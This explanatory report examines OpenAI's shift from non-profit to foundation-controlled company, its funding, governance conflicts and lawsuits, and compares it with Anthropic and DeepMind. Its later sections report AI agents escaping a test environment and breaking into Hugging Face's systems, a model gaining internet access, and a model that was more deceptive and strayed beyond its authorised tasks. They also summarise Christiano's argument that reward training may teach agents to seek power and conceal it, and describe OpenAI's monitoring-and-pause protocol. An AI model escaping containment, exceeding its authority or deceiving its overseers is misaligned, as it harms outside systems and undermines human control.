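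Openness may also make labs more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar, so sharing code could add to this risk. They also find that firms can wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experience, though this is less worrying for safety.

Unlike the work above, *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) addresses why a lab would choose openness, treating it as a way to compete. Each lab wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible. If it opens its model, outside developers improve the model and the lab's reputation may attract staff, but rivals can also use what it releases. The lab opens only if it gains more than its best rival does. Suppose opening would move a lab forward by 3 units. The lab stays closed if its best rival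 would move forward by 5, but opens if that rival is so far ahead that it would gain only 1.

Labs that are behind therefore have the most reason to be open. OpenAI fits this pattern, having published freely when it was catching up and become more secretive as it neared the front. Its leaders gave safety as a reason for closing, but the model predicts the same change in a lab that cares only about winning. A lab's decision to open or close its models is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

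Mladenovic and colleagues also state a condition under which these choices maximise total scientific progress, but the condition doesn't follow from their set-up. In the first example, the lab refuses to open its model even though doing so would add 8 units of total progress. Their mathematical model includes no measure of safety, so it can explain when labs will open their AI models but not whether they should.

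### Assumptions behind the numbers

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or *µ* for real AI labs, and the results are very sensitive to them. With enmity of 0.5 and two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, halving *µ* from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from zero to 0.50. The figure of 0.67 for a hostile race is therefore not a forecast. The models are more useful for comparisons, such as how many new entrants would cancel out a given fall in enmity, but even the direction of some effects can reverse. When each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams makes the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

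The basic model also assumes that each added unit of safety slows a lab by the same amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the general idea of a trade-off between safety and speed, noting that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. But some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and a lab would do that work even in a close race.

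More importantly for OpenAI, these models treat each lab as a single decision-maker with fixed aims, whereas a real lab has a board, managers, staff and investors who may want different things. The models can show what happens if a non-profit's pledges lower enmity, but not whether non-profit status lowers it. The founders' emails suggest that it need not, since Musk wrote of his extreme stress about DeepMind while OpenAI was a charity.

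In most of these models, the disaster is an accident during the race. They therefore leave out people who misuse a released AI model, which makes openness look safer than it is, and outsiders who find flaws the lab missed, which makes openness look riskier than it is.

Real people may also behave differently from the players in the equations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster but riskier. They often chose the unsafe option at every level of risk, and no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. If lab leaders behave the same way, warnings about danger may slow a race less than the models predict, though losing a game matters much less than causing a disaster.

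## Whether a non-profit can pay for frontier AI and keep control of it

At OpenAI, the people with legal control have rarely been the people with the money, a division that models of AI races leave out by treating a lab as a single decision-maker. The founders gave control to a board that answered to no investors, but within four years the lab needed far more money than donors had given it. Since then, the board has had to bargain with people who could withhold money, computing power or their own work.

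### Donations and the price of computing power

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever others did not give. The $1 billion that OpenAI announced in December 2015 was his figure. Not for Private Gain puts the donations received at $130.5 million, about 13% of the announced sum. That was more than Altman and Brockman had first hoped to raise, but by then they needed much more.

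In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that progress depended mainly on ideas from top researchers, and that large computing clusters were useful but less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. A large cluster had once let a lab run many experiments at once but could not make a single big experiment run faster, so a university could still compete with Google. New methods let hundreds of processors work on one experiment. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times larger, and he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

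OpenAI published these emails during its dispute with Musk. In another email, from July 2017, Sutskever asked to expand the lab's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. Donors could have paid for that, but he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially and thought AGI would ultimately take "less than $10B in hardware". That upper limit is more than 75 times everything the donors gave.

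| Date | Who paid | Amount | Valuation of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | Donors | $130.5 million | None, since it had no shares |
| From 2019 | Microsoft | Over $13 billion | Varied |
| October 2024 | Various investors | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | Various investors | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122 billion | $852 billion |

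The Microsoft figure comes from The Decoder, and the figures for the later rounds come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The 2026 round alone was over 900 times as large as all the donations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion contribution to that round depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

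A charity can also borrow, sell services or take government grants. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from a non-profit to a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and then to a "government project" at an unknown date. Borrowing billions would have been difficult for a lab with no products, and the government project never happened. OpenAI could also have stayed small. Its donations would have paid for years of safety research on modest models, but its Charter says that it must be "on the cutting edge" of AI to influence how AI affects society. The founders' experience is good evidence that donations could not pay for a frontier lab, but not that a charity cannot do useful safety work.

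Relying on donors did not protect the board from pressure either. During the 2017 talks about creating a for-profit, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. That September he registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the for-profit. OpenAI says that he withheld funding during the talks and that Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, covered salaries. The other founders refused Musk's terms because they thought giving one person absolute control went against the mission. They also rejected his later proposal to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Musk left in February 2018. That December he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

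This is OpenAI's account, though Musk's emails support much of it. A donor who supplies about a third of a charity's money can use the threat of withdrawing it as leverage, much as an investor would.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that would employ most of the lab's roughly 100 staff (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI designed it to raise money from investors without giving them control.

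1. Investors and employees received a right to share in the company's profits, up to a cap agreed in advance with each of them. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected later caps to be lower.
2. All returns above the caps belonged to the non-profit.
3. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Investors did not elect this board, whose members still chose their own successors.
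4. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company. Where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote.
5. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork opened with a large purple box drawing attention to this.

The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation. Hoffman was also one of the eight directors, alongside three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and four other outsiders.

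Suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round, with returns capped at $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $4 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $3 billion. If the share came to $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

The cap made some gambles less attractive. Suppose OpenAI could test a model patiently and earn this investor a guaranteed $500 million, or rush it out for a 10% chance of $10 billion and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, rushing is worth $1 billion on average, so the investor would prefer to rush. With the cap, rushing is worth only $100 million, so the investor would prefer to wait. But if the choice is between a guaranteed $50 million and a 10% chance of $1 billion, rushing is worth $100 million with or without the cap. The cap therefore discouraged recklessness only when the possible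 winnings exceeded 100 times the investment. For smaller winnings, the investor had the same reasons to hurry as any other shareholder.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it would focus "exclusively" on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to make a return. It began selling access to its models the next year. OpenAI still needed computing power after the first investment, and investors were more likely to keep paying if they could see revenue.

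The signed agreements made it hard for an investor or employee to complain in court that the board had sacrificed profit for the mission, but they could not force the investor to put in more money or the employee to stay.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. They did not need anyone's permission, because the non-profit's board controlled the company, a majority could remove a director without cause, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

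In their public statement, the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed them to take him back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.

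Hours later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed the letter.

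Many employees also stood to lose money. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale would collapse if the company did, so an employee planning to sell $2 million of shares that winter would have had good reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

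One reading is that the structure failed. The board had complete legal control over who ran OpenAI, but it did not control the researchers or the computers. Microsoft supplied the computing power and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so if it had hired the staff, it could have rebuilt most of the lab inside an ordinary company. In their letter, the employees said the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if a lab were about to do something disastrous, but only if closing it also stopped the work. The same people would have continued OpenAI's work at Microsoft, where no charity could have overruled them. Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

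The other reading is that the board used a sound structure badly. The directors asked hundreds of employees to accept Altman's sudden dismissal without telling them what he had done. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and had no permanent successor ready. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research. If so, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model, and the dismissal was a poor test of whether a non-profit board can do that.

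The new board's summary deserves some caution, because the board was formed as a result of Altman's return and never released the full review. Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board cannot oversee safety work that it is misinformed about, so trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests.

Each reading explains part of what happened. A detailed explanation might have kept more of the staff on the board's side, but Microsoft's offer and the value of their shares would still have worked against it. But dismissing a popular chief executive is about the hardest thing a board can do. Employees lose much less when a board holds back a model for a month, and they don't have to work for somebody new. When the Safety and Security Committee later delayed two models, its chair met no resistance. The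 2023 episode is therefore strong evidence that a charity can lose a fight with its own staff and largest investor, but weaker evidence about whether it can control a single release.

### The attempt to end non-profit control

After Altman's return, investors gained influence mainly by attaching conditions to new money. Not for Private Gain cites reports that some investors in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 had made their money conditional on OpenAI removing the profit cap. That December, OpenAI announced its plan to end the non-profit's control. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI risked losing $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. None of these investors could vote out a director of the non-profit, but OpenAI was spending more than it earned, and a lab that does so finds it hard to refuse the investors it needs to keep operating.

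Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the deal on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She hired an investment bank to check the deal and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025, the same month as the open letter, a coalition of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

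By then OpenAI had already backed down, announcing in early May that the non-profit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. A press release is likely to favor the official who issued it, but OpenAI's chairman partly agreed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its discussions with the attorneys general. The legal form mattered here, because no public official would have had this kind of say over who controlled an ordinary company.

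The new plan still needed Microsoft's agreement, since Microsoft reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the old company's profits. The two companies reached a provisional agreement in September 2025. That month, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the non-profit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. The companies completed the restructuring on 28 October. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing as part of the deal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

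The investors got rid of the cap on their returns, and the attorneys general preserved the non-profit's control. The campaigners at Not for Private Gain judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

### What the Foundation received for giving up the cap

At the time of the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. The Foundation plans to first spend $25 billion on health research and protecting society against risks from AI.

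Whether this was a good exchange for the non-profit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% share would give it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but its share would give it $1.3 trillion. The non-profit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion.

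The Foundation therefore has more money to spend in the near future, but it would receive much less in the extreme case the founders designed the cap for, in which AGI creates so much wealth that it matters a great deal who owns it. The exchange also lets the Foundation gain from every rise in the company's value, whereas the old non-profit gained only once investors had reached their caps.

### Who controls the company now

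Most of the conditions set by the attorneys general are in the memorandum that OpenAI and the California Attorney General signed in October 2025. The Foundation keeps control through its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors.

| Decision | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation's board alone | The board may give up the Class N shares |
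| Removing them | The Foundation's board | The memorandum does not make this power exclusive |
| Changing the company's mission, or selling the company | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees |
| Safety and security questions | The company's directors, who may consider only the mission | The memorandum does not define "safety and security" |
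| Stopping the release of a model | The Safety and Security Committee | It depends on the company for information |

The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings, and the company must give him the information its directors get.

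These terms address part of what went wrong in 2023. Directors can use the power to halt a release more easily than the power to dismiss someone, and the rule that they consider only the mission makes it harder for shareholders to challenge a halt in court. But the terms don't stop staff from leaving or investors from withholding money. They may also have less effect on a company that has promised to buy $250 billion of computing power, because it would still owe that money if a long delay cut its revenue.

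The biggest gap is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up control voluntarily by surrendering its Class N shares. Apart from Kolter, everyone on that board also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The conditions therefore protect the Foundation's control better from outside shareholders than from directors who serve both organisations. To reduce the overlap, the attorneys general required one more of the Foundation's directors to leave the company's board within a year. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named that director, according to Not for Private Gain (2026). Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each.

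The attorneys general secured ways to monitor the company. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. If the Foundation intends to approve a change of control or a new mission, the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal.

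The attorney general gets twenty-one days' notice but no veto, so one who objected would have to persuade a court, probably in a hurry. The memorandum is also a contract between two parties, so a future attorney general could agree to end it. Bonta kept some leverage, because he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, and he reserved all his other rights.

The non-profit's board tried to impose its judgement on the company in 2023 but failed, and Kolter has since described delays that his committee requested. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore overstated his case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. But he was right that a legal power is worth little if its holders never use it, and neither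 attorney general can make directors ask hard questions.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a stated charitable purpose, and whoever receives the property must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his donations, which his side put at $38 million, had created such a trust, and that the founders had broken it by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust.

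The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes the trial in Oakland, California. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about a journal entry from the early years, in which Brockman had described the idea of creating a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt". Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control himself and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

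The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue, so he had to show that his claims arose after August 2021. He argued that a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps in 2023, and that the breach was complete only then. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that he could have objected when it created the for-profit in 2019.

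On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The finding was about timing, although OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive". Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the founders had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

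Molo said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, since the date was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The outcome leaves donors in a weak position. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years, and its leaders described each step as a way to serve the mission. A donor who sues early may have little evidence, and one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. This makes the attorneys general more important. They were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not settle what they could argue about OpenAI's charitable duties.

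### The stock market listing

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. Three weeks later, the company filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a listing (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI did not feel pressure to do so. Investors had by then put more than $180 billion into the company (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

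Money may also have affected the timing. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When investors showed less interest than expected, it cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation by early November (Deutscher, 2026). On 1 December the round was still open, and OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. Altman's safety explanation could be sincere, but a company struggling to reach its target price also has a commercial reason to wait.

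Waiting could also cost the company Amazon's conditional $35 billion, which depends on either the listing or the technological milestone. The Foundation's directors are not obliged to pursue either, but they would have to find the money elsewhere if the company achieved neither.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N shares, which the public would not be buying. In September the campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the Safety and Security Committee's contract would survive a listing. But a listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a private PBC need 2% of its shares to challenge how its directors balance profit against the public benefit, which at a $1.25 trillion valuation means $25 billion of stock. In a listed PBC, $2 million of stock is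 enough. The directors' defence would be strongest for a decision about safety, where they are not allowed to consider profit at all. Shareholders who wanted a delayed model released would therefore have a reason to argue that the delay was not really about safety, and a court would have to decide what counts as a safety decision, which the memorandum does not define.

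## How labs with different legal structures have behaved on safety

By December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had controlled a public benefit corporation for just over a year. In that time OpenAI had a serious security incident, paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI faced many of the same pressures under different owners, which allows a rough comparison of the labs' conduct.

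### The Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

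In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million, or 0.02% of its year-end assets, though it had received most of those assets only in late October. The money went to causes such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The Foundation pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the next year, Fortune reported. By early December it had approved grants totaling that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

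US tax law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. A private foundation also cannot normally hold more than a fifth of a company's voting stock. Neither rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation, because it still counts as a public charity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it has that status. The foundation can therefore legally keep control of OpenAI while spending very little.

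The OpenAI Foundation funds technical work to reduce AI's risks through AI resilience, one of its three programmes. These grants could make the world safer whatever OpenAI does, but they are not evidence that the Foundation makes OpenAI itself more careful. Whether it does depends on how the Foundation's directors use their control of OpenAI.

### The Safety and Security Committee

According to OpenAI (2024), its board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with four members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own company's safety decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In an interview quoted by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, Kolter said the committee dealt with "the entire spectrum of safety", from weapons of mass destruction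 to the mental health of chatbot users.

The committee can halt a release, but it does not normally make the release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision. A release goes ahead unless the committee steps in, so it has to notice a problem in time and understand it well enough to overrule people who work on the models every day.

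Its only publicly known interventions are the delays that Kolter described in court in spring 2026, before the security incident in July.

### Two boards and Paul Christiano

The Foundation's board has eleven members, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. The attorneys general had set a deadline for the Foundation to add a second director who, like Kolter, serves only the Foundation. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before that deadline.

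Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He remains a government adviser but, in that role, will not take part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of AI models.

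Christiano's reasons for joining the OpenAI board were not flattering to OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He stressed that these numbers are his personal beliefs and do not come from a model.

He argues that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, perhaps within months but perhaps not for several years. Those AI researchers would build better ones, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also argues that labs' practice of training AI agents to maximize reward could teach the agents to seek power and conceal what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. A rapid jump in ability would make such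 an agent harder to correct and its failures more harmful.

Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He also said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge labs by behaviour they can verify.

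The committee has gained an expert willing to say publicly that OpenAI's safeguards may be inadequate. But he and Kolter have only two of eleven votes on the full board, so their influence depends mostly on the committee's own powers and on how well they persuade directors who serve both organisations.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

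Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. It then released Astra with restrictions. According to Fortune, Astra was the first model above the Critical threshold that OpenAI had planned to release.

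The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

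These decisions were expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same month it was asking private investors for $30 billion.

Everything OpenAI has published about these decisions suggests that management made them. Its two August posts describe what the company decided without mentioning the Foundation or the committee, and Jain is an executive. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced that summer, staff can also pause work. According to Fortune, the monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training or evaluation.

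OpenAI's silence about the committee is only weak evidence that the committee played no part. The public learned of the committee's two earlier requests for delay only through Kolter's testimony. The committee may have demanded the pauses in private, or management may have acted first because it expected the committee, which has a veto, to object. But there is no public sign that the committee stopped managers from doing anything they wanted to do in August or September.

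### The critics' verdict after one year

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics of the restructuring, marked the first anniversary of the agreement with the attorneys general. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent. It is harsher on safety, accusing the company of removing safety from its mission statement and then dismantling its safety teams.

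The stronger criticism is of OpenAI's governance. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. D'Angelo had been a founding member of the Safety and Security Committee. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The ban on distributing a charity's surplus to insiders offers little protection, because the company signs these contracts and the money goes to its suppliers. A director who owns part of a supplier gains when OpenAI buys more computing power, so they have a personal reason to prefer growth.

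The evidence on safety teams is less convincing. The website lists four teams that OpenAI dissolved, but the list comes from a careers blog and the timing is inconsistent. In one place all four teams close after the restructuring, and in another they close over roughly two years. OpenAI disbanded two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, when it still had its capped-profit structure. The fourth team, Preparedness, matters more because it reportedly closed shortly before the July incident.

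The pauses count in OpenAI's favour, but they came after its agents had attacked another company. They show that OpenAI will give up time and money once something has gone wrong. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model reached customers. The critics have good grounds for saying that the Foundation has shown little independence, but their safety grade is too harsh if it ignores what management did from August onwards.

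### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and investors own most of it. In September 2023, it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to stop those investors from having the final say. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's non-profit always have.

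Christiano was one of the five original trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government. The others were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who both ran global health charities, and Zach Robinson, who led an effective altruism charity. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. In January 2026 the trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

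The trust holds a special class of shares, whose only important right is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it could elect grew in stages from one of five to a majority. The trust was slow to use this power. It chose its first director, the technology executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis.

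A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the required percentage when it announced the trust, but said the percentage would rise as the trust gained power. If the threshold were 80%, founders and employees with 21% of the votes could protect the trust against every other investor. But if those founders and employees turned against the trust, outside investors might join them. The trust is therefore better protected against investors alone than against investors and founders acting together. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week before OpenAI did, and a listing would bring in new stockholders.

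The trust also has no veto over models. Under the safety policy Anthropic had in 2025, the chief executive and another senior manager decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and they had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board had to approve changes to the policy, but the company only had to consult the trust about them.

Anthropic used that power in February 2026 to revise its safety policy. The old policy promised not to train or release more capable models unless the company had adequate safeguards ready. Time magazine reported that the new version dropped this promise. Anthropic would instead consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Race models predict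 this reasoning from a lab with close rivals, and Anthropic accepted it despite having both PBC status and a trust.

Two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. As at OpenAI, management seems to have made this decision. The trust may have influenced the decision by choosing directors who care about safety, but nobody has shown that it did.

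On paper, OpenAI's committee is more powerful than Anthropic's trust, because it can stop a model directly, whereas the trust can act only by replacing directors. But the trust's members are more independent. None of them has a duty to Anthropic's stockholders, while almost every director of OpenAI's Foundation also serves the company the Foundation controls.

### Labs without such bodies, and charities that stayed small

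Google DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight but failed to get it. After Google bought the company in 2014, they negotiated for years for more independence. According to a 2021 report in The Wall Street Journal, one idea was a legal structure like a non-profit's, because the founders thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and kept control, leaving a group of its own executives to review DeepMind's work. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams. DeepMind's managers answer to Google's, and no outside body can stop a release on the public's behalf.

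DeepMind's founders failed to win independence from Google, which shows how much depends on timing. They asked after they had sold the company, when Google had little reason to give up something it had paid for. OpenAI's investors had to bargain with its non-profit board because the board existed before they arrived.

Elon Musk's xAI shows how easily a company can drop its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its own public purpose. CNBC reported the change more than a year later. No attorney general had to approve it, because xAI was never a charity.

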